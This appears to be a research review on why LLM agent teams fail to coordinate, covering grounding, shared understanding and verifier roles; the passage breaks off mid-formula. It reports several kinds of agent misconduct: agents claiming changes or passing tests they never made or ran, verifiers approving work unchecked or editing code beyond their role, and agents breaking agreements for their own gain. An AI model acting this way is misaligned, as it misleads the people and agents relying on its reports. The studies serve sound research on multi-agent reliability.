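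The exact percentages deserve little weight. With only 50 runs, the true share of wrong expectations could be anywhere from about 29 to 56 percent, so it may not be the most common cause. The three categories also add up to 100 percent, so no run is counted as failing because an agent wrote bad code. Yet even the best model failed more than half the tasks when it worked alone, so some of its pairs would probably have failed even with perfect coordination.

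In all three cases, the partners ended up understanding the program differently, so saying that they lacked a shared mental model describes the failures but does not explain them. An agent that never received an answer needs more information, and one that believed a false report needs a way to check it. Neither remedy would have helped the agents in the largest group, which already had the right information in their contexts but did not use it.

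### Do agents distrust each other's reports?

Khatua and colleagues suggest that the wrong expectations may come from training. Because users sometimes try to mislead models, developers train them to rely on evidence and resist claims they cannot check. Agents with separate copies of a program cannot check each other's reports, so an agent may disregard a partner's true report as it would a suspicious claim from a user.

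In one published example, an agent reported that it had replaced a function for editing one file with a function for editing several. Its partner relied on the code it could see rather than on this report, and replied that it would continue "based on the current state I see", in which the old function still existed. After the merge, the program passed a list of files to code that expected a single file name.

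In the same study's broken commitments, however, agents accepted false reports. One agent promised to add code at lines 100 to 104 and never did, and its partner relied on that promise in its own work. More trust would have made these cases worse. Agents in the hidden-profile experiments also tended to agree with their teammates too quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a general resistance to unproven claims.

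Another, simpler explanation doesn't involve trust. An agent working on a program rereads its own copy of the files many times, while a message from its partner appears once and is followed by more and more text in the context. When the agent writes the relevant code, it may just follow the files it read most recently, and so make the same mistake even if it believed the whole message.

Khatua and colleagues did not test their hypothesis. To test it, the harness could copy an agent when it starts to write the affected code and ask the copy what the program will contain after the merge. If the copy mentions the partner's change but says it cannot confirm it, distrust is a likely explanation. If the copy leaves the change out, the agent has probably lost track of it. If the copy describes the change correctly but the original then writes code that doesn't account for it, the agent has the right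 expectation and fails to act on it.

An agent that distrusts its teammate needs evidence, while one that has lost track needs a reminder at the right moment. To provide evidence, Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the relevant lines of code into their messages. Pasted code is more specific than a description, so it might also help an agent that has lost track. An improvement from pasting would therefore not by itself show that distrust was the cause.

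### Measuring shared models among agents

Several researchers have tried to quantify shared mental models or to have language models track them, but it is not always clear that their methods measure belief.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication to Completion*, simulate software teams of 5 to 17 agents in which messages and meetings take up working time. They introduce an "alignment factor" as a stand-in for the shared mental model. It is a number between 0.01 and 1 for each agent and task, and it starts at 0.3. When an agent receives a message, the simulator rates how relevant and useful the message is and raises the number by up to 0.5. The factor then determines how much the agent gets done:

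effective progress = hours worked × alignment factor

An agent with a factor of 0.3 completes three hours' worth of work in ten hours. If a helpful message raises the factor to 0.6, the agent completes six hours' worth in the same time. The formula itself makes the team faster when messages are good, so the experiment cannot show whether understanding has this effect on real work.

The alignment factor rates the messages each agent has received and does not compare the beliefs of different agents. Nobody asks the agents what they think the task is. Two agents could both reach 0.8 after reading useful messages and still understand the task in incompatible ways. Teams that did not communicate scored exactly 0.30, the starting value, on every task, and would have scored the same if every agent had understood its task perfectly. The factor therefore measures message traffic, weighted by quality.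 Lu and colleagues use it mainly to study when the benefits of communication justify the overhead, and it may be good enough for that purpose.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, come closer to measuring belief, but in people rather than agents. They used recordings of human pairs in which a searcher moves through a building and a director guides the search by voice from an incomplete map. Three language models read the transcripts of six conversations (1,142 utterances) and recorded, after each utterance, what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Two people did the same from the transcripts. The researchers then compared these records with a reference version that two people had made using video of what the searcher saw.

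| Reader of the transcripts | Reported discrepancies with the reference version |
| --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 1,265 |
| Gemma | 1,265 |
| People | 1,578 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3,398 |

Language models counted the discrepancies behind these totals, which suggest that two of the models tracked the pairs better than people did. Each model judged its own records, and Claude judged the people's. When the researchers checked one conversation by hand, only 52 percent of the discrepancies that Claude had found in the people's records were real, compared with between 73 percent (Claude) and 88 percent (o3-mini) of those found in the models' records. That leaves 98 real discrepancies for the people in this conversation, 147 for Gemma, 155 for o3-mini and 383 for Claude, so the people probably did best.

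The models often added beliefs without evidence. They had particular trouble with descriptions of places and with the hesitations and false starts of ordinary speech. People without the video also made many mistakes, so the words alone were often not enough to work out what the pair believed. The reference version also relies on what observers inferred from the video, since nobody asked the searcher or the director what they believed.

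This method might suit agents better than people. Messages between agents contain no hesitations, and a harness can log everything an agent has read and done. But an observer that reads only the messages would miss the failures that make shared mental models interesting. In the largest group of failures in CooperBench, the messages were clear, and an observer would have concluded from them that both agents knew the plan.

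In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) question each agent after every action about the state of the task, its teammates' intentions and its own reasoning. From the answers, the researchers calculate how confident the agents are that they understand the task in the same way, and how similar their answers are.

The agents' confidence was nearly useless for predicting success. In one task, an agent describes a route on a map and another draws it. Llama-4 agents scored 0.05 out of 1 for accuracy and reported a confidence of 0.95. GPT-5.5 agents scored 0.52 with a confidence of 0.93. When the agent giving directions could watch the drawing, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose to 0.98, but its confidence rose only to 0.94.

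The similarity score comes closer to what psychologists measure, but it may miss disagreements. Chen and colleagues calculate it with a program that compares the general meaning of two texts. Such a program would probably rate "the option is on by default" and "the option is off by default" as very similar, because they are about the same thing and use almost the same words. For the Jinja2 agents, whether the code worked depended on that one-word difference. Copies of the same model also tend to phrase things alike, which could raise the score even when they disagree.

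A more direct measure would be to ask both agents specific questions with short answers, such as which of them will edit a certain function or what its default value will be. Researchers could compare the answers with each other to see whether the agents agree, and with the code to see whether they are right. Psychologists can seldom question a human team without interrupting it, but a harness can question copies of the agents while the originals keep working. Researchers would still need to check the answers against what the agents do next, because an agent can describe its partner's plan correctly and then write code that ignores it.

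## Common ground: how agents fail to establish that they understood each other

In conversation, people keep their expectations aligned by checking, mostly without noticing, that the other person has understood each remark. Psychologists call this grounding. People use statements, questions and acknowledgements to build common ground, which is what each party believes the others have understood. A fact that one agent has sent and another has received is not yet common ground, because the sender does not know how the receiver interpreted it.

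### Presenting and accepting

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the standard account. It divides a contribution to a conversation into a presentation, in which one person says something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one real conversation from the paper, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Alan said the whole question in his first turn, but on this account he had not succeeded in asking it until Barbara understood it.

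Speakers usually look for positive evidence that they have been understood, not just an absence of complaints. This evidence can be an "uh huh", a reply that fits the question, or a listener's continued attention. Speakers apply the grounding criterion, which requires both people to believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. A nod is enough for gossip, but customers who rang British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 percent of the time. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of a man who, when arranging to meet someone, will want strong evidence if he hates being stood up in public.

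When an agent repeats back what it understood, this helps only if its partner checks it for mistakes. One of the Jinja2 agents misreported the default setting of its partner's option, and the partner did not correct it.

### Why a practical standard is enough

If every remark needs positive evidence that it was understood, a conversation seems never to end. If Barbara's "uh huh" counts as a remark, Alan has to show that he understood it, and she then has to show that she understood him. Halpern and Moses's two generals have the same problem, because no number of messages over an unreliable channel can give them common knowledge of the plan to attack.

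People avoid an endless exchange of acknowledgments by moving on. In another of Clark and Brennan's examples, one speaker dictates a book's identification number, the other repeats it, the first says yes, and the second says thanks. The thanks begin the next step of the conversation, which shows that the previous one is finished, so the first speaker doesn't have to acknowledge them.

The generals cannot settle for this, because one who attacks alone loses the battle, but coding agents can arrange their work so that a lost message does little harm. Suppose A wants to write a section of a program that B has not started. A announces its plan repeatedly until B acknowledges it, and only then starts to write. B leaves the section alone as soon as it reads the announcement, so it can act without knowing whether its acknowledgement arrived. If an acknowledgement goes missing, A waits longer than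 necessary, but the two never both write the section.

Communication between agents usually fails after a message arrives, when the recipient misreads it or loses track of it. A reply of "Understood" shows little more than that the message arrived, since a language model can write the word whether or not it will act on the message. A restatement of the plan, or a next step that fits it, is better evidence that the recipient understood.

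How people establish that they understood each other also depends on the medium. People talking face to face can nod, look puzzled or interrupt at the right word. In email they can't, and because each change of speaker takes effort, they try to do more in a single turn. But they can reread earlier messages and revise their own before sending. Messages between agents are most like email, since an agent cannot see whether its teammate is paying attention but can usually reread the whole conversation.

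### Two halves of a maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested how well 32 models build common ground when nobody tells them how to communicate. Two agents each receive a copy of the same six-by-six maze with about half of the cells hidden, and together the two copies show the whole maze. The agents must agree on every move, and they lose if they step into a wall. The main score is the share of the shortest route that they complete.

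In one conversation between two Grok-3 agents, the first gave positions as (row, column) and the second as (column, row), but neither stated which order it was using. The start and the goal lay on the diagonal, where both orders give the same coordinates, so these positions did not reveal the difference. The second agent then reported a wall at (1,2), which the first could see was clear. Two accurate maps of the same maze can't contradict each other, so this was good evidence of a misunderstanding. But the first agent accepted that its clear cell was a wall, apologised, and agreed to move down into the cell where the wall actually was.

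Half of the models solved nearly every maze when a single agent saw the full map. About a third did significantly worse when a single agent received the two half-maps, and almost all did worse when two copies of the model each had one half. GPT-5 was the main exception, with an average score of 0.99 in pairs. Pairs of GPT-4.1 mini agents scored 0.39 and completed 1 percent of the mazes. People avoid endless acknowledgement by moving on, but Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the last move instead of proposing the next one, which partly explains their score of 0.48.

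The strongest models began differently. In the opening message that Davidson and colleagues reproduce, o3 wrote out its map row by row, explained how it numbered the cells, and asked what was in the cells it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini said that it could move right and asked what its partner saw. When o3 wrote the first message and a GPT-4.1 mini agent then took over, the pair did much better than two GPT-4.1 mini agents alone. o3 had seen only half the maze, so it couldn't have given away the solution. But its message also gave its partner a clear map of that half, which may have helped as much as the agreement on how to describe the maze.

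The researchers also had language models rate conversations from 53 pairings for grounding. A pair scored higher if its agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them early. These ratings correlated with the pairs' results at 0.69. Planning more than three moves ahead had no measurable benefit without grounding, and its benefit grew as grounding improved. The analysis controlled for differences in the models' strength, but Davidson and colleagues warn against treating it as proof of causation.

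The agents were told that the game was timed and that they should hurry up, which may have enlarged the gap. A pair that hurries skips the messages that build common ground. A single agent received the same warning but had no partner to check anything with.

### The collaboration tax

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended this design to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models from seven providers. For a model *M* and a task *T*, they define the tax as

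tax(*M*, *T*) = *s*(solo) − *s*(pair)

The coordination gap is *s*(solo) − *s*(pair), where *s*(solo) is the model's average score when one agent has the whole puzzle, and *s*(pair) is its average when two copies have half each and exchange messages. Scores range from 0 to 1, with partial credit for nearly correct answers. A model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 in pairs has a coordination gap of 0.3. Each average comes from 50 runs. The single agent could revise its answer once, to make up for the corrections that a partner might offer.

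The spatial puzzles are mostly mazes and routes. The relational ones involve family trees and networks, and the constraint puzzles include scheduling meetings and seating guests. In a third arrangement, a single agent received both partial views and had to merge them itself.

| Average score of 11 models | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, whole puzzle | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
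| One agent, both halves | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Two agents, one half each | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Tax | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A single agent lost very little when merging the halves. Between 80 and 86 percent of the loss appeared only when two agents had to merge them through conversation.

Sun and colleagues chose puzzles that one agent should be able to solve alone, but GPT-4o mini averaged only 0.58 alone, compared with 0.99 for GPT-5. Two of the puzzles, a crossword and one about linking points on a grid, also fell short of this aim. GPT-5 still scored 0.93 in pairs, while the weakest models lost about half of their solo score. On the constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro even did slightly better in pairs than alone. As on HiddenBench, the failure is shrinking as models improve.

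Pairs of unequal models scored closer to the stronger model's usual level than to the weaker one's. GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35 with a copy of itself, but between 0.71 and 0.76 with GPT-5. In the maze study, such pairs often did better when the stronger model spoke first. In these 32 puzzles, speaking order made no consistent difference, and GPT-5 did better when its weak partner spoke first.

### Four steps that failed conversations skip

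To find out where conversations went wrong, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe 700 failures in its own words. A program sorted the descriptions into 16 groups, which the researchers arranged into four steps based on Clark and Brennan's theory. They then wrote an instruction for each step.

| Step | A conversation that lacked it | Added instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded claims | An agent mixed up rows and columns and reported walls where neither map had any | Cite a source for every number or position, and keep anything assumed out of the final answer |
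| Questions | Two agents announced clues to a logic puzzle in turn, asked for none, and got 1 answer in 12 right | In your second message, ask your partner for one specific fact |
| Combining both views | Two agents agreed on the first move of a maze and declared the game over | Before proposing an answer, list the facts from both views and what follows from them |
| Recomputing | An agent sent its partner across a cell that its own combined map marked as a wall, and ended the game in the same message | Before the game ends, the other agent must redo the work step by step |

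The last instruction rules out a bare "I agree". It therefore raises the standard of evidence from an acknowledgement to a demonstration.

Each of the four steps was more common in successful conversations than in failed ones. Two thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two steps, and 13 percent had all four, so those failed for some other reason. These counts come from a language model that judged each conversation. Four human experts who read 100 of the conversations agreed with each other only moderately on some steps, especially on whether every claim had a source.

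The match with the theory is partly the researchers' own doing, since they used it to arrange the groups. It is also a loose match. Clark and Brennan are concerned with whether a listener has understood a remark, and a listener can understand a false one perfectly. Citing sources and recomputing also test whether the remark is true. (Agents whose assigned role is to check other agents' work bring problems of their own.)

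### Which instructions recovered the loss

With all four instructions, pairs recovered 38.3 percent of the tax (95 percent confidence interval: about 24 to 52 percent). Sun and colleagues then removed one instruction at a time.

| Share of the tax recovered | Spatial | Relational | Constraint | All puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four instructions | 27.1% | 41.4% | 52.5% | 38.3% |
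| Without citing sources | 37.3% | −2.4% | 45.6% | 27.7% |
| Without the question | 12.1% | 18.4% | 28.2% | 18.4% |
| Without combining views | 30.3% | 27.5% | 55.2% | 36.3% |
| Without recomputing | 2.3% | 2.8% | 29.4% | 9.9% |

They conclude that each kind of puzzle has its own weak point: recomputing for spatial puzzles, grounded claims for relational puzzles, and questions for constraint puzzles. The evidence is strongest for the first. On the relational puzzles, removing the recomputing instruction did almost as much harm as removing the one about sources, and on the constraint puzzles it did almost as much harm as removing the question. Many of these figures have margins of error of 20 to 40 points. Recomputing seems to have helped on every kind of puzzle, but the rest of the pattern could easily change in a larger experiment.

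The instruction to combine both views made hardly any difference, although failure to combine them was the best single predictor of the tax in ordinary conversations. This may be because an agent that has to recompute the answer must collect the facts from both views anyway.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. The main result is a gain of 0.079 in the average score, but a separate analysis of the same instructions, on 31 of the puzzles, shows a rise from 0.402 to 0.439, less than half as much. Sun and colleagues do not say which model or models they used for this test. The starting score of 0.402 is far below the average of about 0.6 for pairs of all 11 models, which suggests that they used a weak model. The instructions might help less with a model that already takes these steps unprompted, as o3 did in its first message about the maze.

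The average number of turns per conversation also fell, from 18.2 to 15.9, but the conversations contained 43 percent more text. The agents did more in each turn, as people do in email.

### Four puzzles for GPT-4o

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) adapted four puzzles from psychological research on conversation. Pairs of GPT-4o agents had 30 turns to solve each puzzle, looking at screenshots and writing messages. The researchers ran 400 conversations with ordinary instructions and 200 with additional instructions.

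| Puzzle | What the agents have to do | Solved | Solved with added instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tangrams | One describes four abstract figures, and the other picks them out in order | 34% | 46% |
| Map | One sees the map and directs the other to a destination | 55% | 68% |
| Grid | They copy a pattern, but one can place only crosses and the other only circles | 73% | 80% |
| Scenes | They find the four differences between their two pictures | 80% | 88% |
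| All four | | 60.5% | 70.5% |

GPT-4o also read the transcripts and listed 1,621 errors, which the researchers sorted into six types with a clustering program. Failures to verify progress made up 34.7 percent of the errors, and failures to use feedback 21.2 percent. Unclear or redundant communication, which Hernandez and Wilson call grounding failure, accounted for 17.4 percent. The remaining errors were losing track of what the pair had already tried (15.1 percent), poor spatial reasoning (6.0 percent) and misread images (5.6 percent).

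*PARLEY* used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both player and judge, so the judge may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes as a player. *PARLEY* also has no run in which a single agent holds all the information, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with collaboration. For example, an agent that misreads a grid would also misread it when working alone.

Ignored feedback was the clearest sign of trouble, appearing in 78.5 percent of the failed conversations and 21.5 percent of the successful ones. In one conversation, an agent submitted a sequence of figures, learned that two were wrong, tried another sequence, and then submitted the first one again. The difference between the two percentages probably overstates the harm, because failed conversations run to the 30-turn limit and so have more turns in which an agent can ignore feedback.

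Verification errors, such as declaring a puzzle finished too early, were more common in successes (89.3 percent of conversations) than in failures (70.3 percent). Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs were more active, so they checked more often and made more mistakes in checking, but recovered from them. The mixture of puzzles probably matters too. About 61 percent of the verification errors came from the grid and scene puzzles, which were the easiest and accounted for 63 percent of the successes but only 30 percent of the failures. Verification errors would therefore be common among successes even if they did harm on every puzzle. When the researchers controlled for the puzzle and for other errors, a conversation with a verification error was about 16 percentage points more likely to fail.

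The added instructions had one part for each type of error. They told agents to treat first impressions as guesses, never to resubmit a rejected answer, to change one thing at a time, to state what each piece of feedback meant, to change strategy after two failures, and to describe things precisely and confirm that the partner had understood. The overall improvement of 10 points is statistically significant, but the gains on the individual puzzles are not. Only the last instruction is about grounding, and most of the others would be good advice for an agent working alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better grounding.

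### Agreements that did not last until the action

Agents can also establish common ground and then fail to use it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents shared a stock of resources, such as wood and stone, that each needed for private projects. Each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders simultaneously. If their combined orders exceeded the stock, neither earned anything. Each game had four rounds.

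Each agent earned its own reward, so many of the games involved a conflict of interest. In the third of the games most relevant here, both agents could get their own best result at once. Two copies of the same model found the best joint result in about 70 percent of those games, compared with 40 percent when they could not talk. Every model had solved the same problems when working alone with full information.

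Across all the games, a judging model found a broken agreement in 41.7 percent of the rounds in which the orders exceeded the stock. In some cases, the agent that had proposed the division worked out its order from scratch in its private notes, without mentioning the proposal. In others, the proposer switched to a plan with a higher payoff for itself. Switching plans this way looks more like self-interest than lost understanding, so the figure overstates how often the agents lost common ground.

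The researchers then told both agents in one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, everything about each other's projects before they began to talk. Mistaken beliefs about the partner's situation fell from 37.5 to 1.0 percent of rounds, but broken agreements hardly changed (14.8 to 13.8 percent). The agents also became more likely to repeat a poor division they could have improved, perhaps because they settled on a plan sooner and did not reconsider it.

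When people talk, a remark that both sides have accepted normally stays accepted. These agents could accept an agreement and later not act on it, just as the coding agents ignored a partner's plan that was in their contexts. The harness could show both agents the agreed quantities just before they order, to test whether they had lost track of the agreement or chosen to break it.

### Do agents give way where people insist?

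Hernandez and Wilson think that agents misunderstand one another in different ways than people do. In the psychological experiments they cite, people overrated their own viewpoint, even when they knew that their partner had different information. The GPT-4o agents sometimes did the opposite and gave up a correct position when their partner disagreed.

The evidence for this contrast is weak. It consists of excerpts from conversations, and the researchers did not count how often agents gave way. Excessive compliance is not one of their six types of error. No people solved the same puzzles, and all the agents ran on the same model.

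Other studies support part of it. The Grok-3 agent gave up a cell that its own map showed was clear. In the negotiation games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44 percent of its partners' explicit proposals and GPT-5 mini accepted 21 percent, often before either side knew enough to judge them. In the maze study, conversations that a weak model started contained fewer disagreements, but the difference was not quite significant.

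Stronger models were less compliant. In one maze, Gemini 2.5 Flash objected that a cell was a wall. Its partner, Grok-3 mini, pointed out that the map Gemini had shared earlier showed the cell as clear, and Gemini admitted its mistake. Davidson and colleagues also found that strong models were more likely than medium ones to argue about strategy or what their terms meant.

Agents overrate their own viewpoint too. The *CooperBench* agent that relied on the code it could see instead of its partner's report, and Anthropic's lead agent when it gave vague instructions, made much the same mistake as the people in those experiments. Agents may tend to give way when a partner contradicts them openly but keep their own view when the partner's message only implies they are wrong. To test this, researchers could give people and agents the same puzzle, plant a false belief in one member of each pair,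 and vary whether that member states the belief or only acts on it.

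## Who checks: work that each agent believes another has verified

Common ground lets an agent know what its partner means by "the refund function works", but not whether anyone has run the function. To know that, the agent needs the claim's verification status, meaning whether someone has checked the claim, who did so and how. Teams often assign the checking to a verifier, an agent whose role is to accept or reject another agent's work.

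Suppose a team of agents changes how an online shop pays refunds. The agents state in their final report that refunds work, but a customer who returns one of three items gets a refund for all three. At least four failures could lead to this report.

| What went wrong | How it happened | What the log contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody had the job of checking | The coder thought the release agent would run the tests, and the release agent thought the coder had | No test and no instruction to run one |
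| The assigned agent did not check | The verifier read the coder's message and approved | An instruction to test, but no test |
| The agent checked badly | The verifier tested full refunds only | A test that could not have found the fault |
| Someone misreported the result | The verifier wrote "partial refunds not tested", and a summary left this out | A correct verdict, then a different claim |

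The user reads the same sentence in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Making the verifier stricter can't help if nobody asks it to check, and assigning the check more clearly won't correct a later summary that misstates the result.

### Checks that never happened

Ma and colleagues call the first failure a "verification vacuum" in their taxonomy of workplace risks. A required check has no clear owner, and each agent's records point to another agent. No agent has called a tool, collected evidence or done a real review, yet the case closes with every signature in place, or circulates indefinitely. In their example, a difficult contract moves between procurement, legal and finance until it has every approval, although none of them has reviewed the exceptions. They did not include this risk in their experiments, so they offer no estimate of how common it is.

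They did find related failures when they had an auditing agent read 100 logs from other researchers' systems. In one, a programming agent could not reproduce a bug because a library was not installed. It said so, but also included the output it predicted for the test. The planning agent mistook this prediction for real output and declared the patch verified. In another, a planner recorded that a step had failed and then marked it as completed. The coding agents in *CooperBench* that reported changes they had never made left their partners with the same kind of false belief.

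### How often verifiers approved bad work

In many agent teams, only the instructions separate the roles, so a verifier can rewrite the code it should be judging. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses operating system permissions to prevent this.

| Role | Full requirements | Code | Final verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | Reads them | No access | No |
| Executor | Sees only a short brief | Edits and runs it | No |
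| Verifier | Reads them | Reads it, along with the executor's test logs | Yes |

The benchmark has 851 task templates, 650 of which come from bug reports in open-source projects. A script grades the finished work, which passes only if it meets every check.

To study the verdicts, Kim and colleagues tried three small models in every combination of roles. Each of the 27 teams attempted 25 tasks three times. Of the 2,025 runs, 1,083 ended with a valid verdict. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

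| Verifier | Bad submissions it approved | Sound submissions it rejected | Share of its approvals that were sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36.3% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.1% | 0% | 41.2% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 77.0% | 18.6% | 44.6% |
| All three | 49.4% | 6.6% | 42.6% |

The first column shows the false acceptance rate, which is how often verifiers approve work that fails an objective test. Overall, they approved about half of the bad submissions and rejected few of the sound ones.

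The other 942 runs had no valid verdict because of software errors, timeouts or verifiers that never finished. If we treat these as bad submissions that the verifier rejected, false acceptance falls to 22.3 percent. This is generous to the verifiers, since one that never answers has not caught anything. If we instead count every missing verdict as a failure, two thirds of all runs ended without a correct verdict.

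The script may also grade some submissions incorrectly, so Kim and colleagues audited the grading of their 90 leaderboard tasks. The grading passed the audit for 57 of them. On audited tasks, the verifiers still approved 38.7 percent of the bad submissions.

### Three kinds of bad verdict

Kim and colleagues found three recurring patterns in the 384 false acceptances. In an optimistic verdict, the verifier approves without looking at the executor's evidence, which Claude Haiku 4.5 did most often. In an echo verdict, typical of Gemini-3 Flash, the verifier repeats the executor's claim that the work is complete without checking it against the requirements. In the third pattern, the verifier tries to edit the code instead of judging it.

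The optimistic and echo verdicts belong in the second row of the refund table, because the verifier gave a verdict without doing the check. Its instructions clearly told it to check every requirement and to approve only if the work met all of them.

The verifiers also could not run any commands, so they had to judge the work by reading the code and the executor's test logs. The 49.4 percent figure therefore applies to small models reviewing by reading. A verifier that can run the program might do much better.

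Permissions kept the verifiers in their role without making the teams more successful. In a separate comparison, verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when only the instructions separated the roles, and 72 times when operating system permissions enforced the separation. The teams completed 42.7 percent of the tasks with instructions alone and 40.5 percent with permissions, which is not a significant difference. A developer who looked only at the success rate would not have noticed that many verifiers were doing the executor's job.

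### What an approval is worth

An agent that receives approved work needs to know how likely it is to be sound. This depends on the verifier's error rates and on how much of the work was sound to begin with. As an illustration, suppose that 40 percent of submissions are sound, and that the verifier rejects 19 percent of the sound ones and approves 49.4 percent of the bad ones. Of 1,000 submissions:

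| | Sound | Bad | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 324 | 296 | 620 |
| Rejected | 76 | 304 | 380 |

Only 324 of the 620 approved submissions are sound, or 52 percent. In general, if *s* is the share of submissions that are sound, *r* the share of sound ones that the verifier rejects, and *a* the share of bad ones that it approves, then

P(sound | approved) = *s*(1 − *r*) / [*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*]

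An approval raises the chance that the work is sound only from 40 to 52 percent. A rejection is more informative, since 80 percent of rejected submissions are bad.

These inputs do not describe any real team. The 40 percent is invented, and the 19 percent is roughly the rejection rate of Gemini-3 Flash, the highest of the three verifiers. With the overall rate of 6.6 percent instead, an approved submission would be sound 56 percent of the time. The share of work that was sound before checking matters more. With the original error rates, an approved submission is sound 87 percent of the time if that share is 80 percent, and 29 percent of the time if it is 20 percent.

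This also explains why the three verifiers' approvals were about equally reliable. GPT-5.4 Mini was much stricter than Gemini-3 Flash, but only 22 percent of the submissions it judged were sound, compared with 43 percent of those Gemini judged.

### Whether teams did better without a verifier

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used Gemini-3 Flash for every role on 155 tasks. When they removed the verifier, submissions passed a larger share of the script's checks, by an average of 5.5 percentage points.

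The harm must come from what verifiers do when they object. False acceptance can't explain it, because a team without a verifier submits all its bad work too. In one task, based on a bug in the web framework Django, the executor had written a patch that would have improved the score. The verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke one of the original tests while adding it. In a different task, though, the verifier rejected two attempts that would have broken a build, and the team then succeeded where a single agent had failed.

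The loss does not seem to be general. Kim and colleagues also ran 13 models on 90 tasks with and without a verifier. Seven models completed more tasks with the verifier, five completed fewer, and one completed the same number. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest, completed 37.8 percent with a verifier and 33.3 percent without. Most of the differences are small for a sample of 90 tasks, but they give little reason to drop verifiers altogether.

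### Requirements that never reached the code

A verifier has more errors to catch when the executor has not followed the requirements. In 792 runs on 15 tasks, Kim and colleagues looked for the most important words and numbers from each specification. The planner's messages contained 79 percent of them, but the executor's commands and their results contained only 24 percent. Of those that the planner sent, an average of 21 percent per run appeared in the executor's work, and the median was 13 percent.

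The 21 percent is a lower bound, since an executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words. For example, if the planner tells it to keep passwords out of the error log, the executor can comply by deleting a line.

This loss resembles the largest group of failures in *CooperBench*, in which agents had a partner's message in their context and did not use it. That comparison fits better than the one Kim and colleagues make, to the poor transactive memory of newly formed human teams. The executor did not have to work out who knew the requirements, because the planner had already sent most of them.

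### People approved bad work too

Kim and colleagues also ran 40 sessions with 18 people. One person worked alone in 12 sessions, one person worked with two agents in 17, and three people took the separate roles in 11.

The human verifiers approved all 11 submissions from the human teams, but none passed the script. Half met at least 83 percent of the checks, and a few might have passed in the original environment, because the researchers could not fully recreate one of the tests when they graded the work afterwards. When people worked with agents, they approved 16 of 17 submissions, of which four passed the script. These sessions had a median length of three minutes, compared with 26 minutes for the human teams.

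In a survey, the human teams rated the verifier as useful, and only 4 of 32 responses named missed verification as a main factor in the outcome. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the agents' high rate of false acceptance. The contrast is unconvincing because the survey recorded what people believed about their checking, and the graded submissions suggest they were wrong. People who approve bad work have no reason to report a missed check unless they learn that the work was bad. Still, the study can't show whether people verify better or worse than agents, because it had 11 sessions, mostly on hard tasks, and none produced a clearly sound submission.

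### How "unverified" drops out of a summary

Even an honest report can lose its verification status when agents pass it on. One agent might write that a supplier calls a part certified, but that nobody has confirmed this. The next agent shortens the message to "the part is certified", which leaves out the reason to doubt the claim.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) calls this verification-status laundering and finds that it happens in ordinary handoffs without intent to deceive. Summaries sometimes omit a claim's verification status, and the shorter notes that agents store as memory omit it more often. In other cases the caveat survives but ends up apart from its claim, so a reader can't tell what remains unconfirmed.

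An agent that has to approve an action then becomes much more likely to approve it. Hu found that many models mistakenly treat a claim not labelled as verified or unverified almost as they treat a verified one. Hu studied claims that an action was authorised, but a report that "the tests passed" could lose its label in the same way.

Keeping the word "unverified" only partly solves the problem. It made some models reject legitimate requests as well as risky ones, without making them better at telling the two apart. Other models approved the request despite the warning. Instructions not to trust unverified claims also had mixed results.

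### Auditors that repeat what they read

A team might add an auditor to find out afterwards where a mistake began. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) describes six agents that handle the steps of a supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. A defect enters at one of the first five steps. Each agent reports whether it noticed a problem, what it saw and which step it suspects. A separate model then reads the reports and names the step where the defect entered.

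In 95 percent of runs, the auditor named a step that at least one agent had suspected. The table compares its accuracy when it read the full reports, the same reports without the line naming the suspected step, and the original documents.

| Agents in the chain, and whether any suspected the right step | Full reports | Without the suspected step | Original documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
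| GPT-4.1 Mini, no | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |

When no agent suspected the right step, the auditor did far worse than random guessing, which would be right 20 percent of the time. Its results with the original documents show that it could find the answer, but the agents' conclusion led it away from evidence it could otherwise have used.

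Removing the conclusion also had a cost, because the auditor lost useful information when the agents were right. The average effect on these runs is

Δ = P(wrong) × Δ(wrong) + P(right) × Δ(right)

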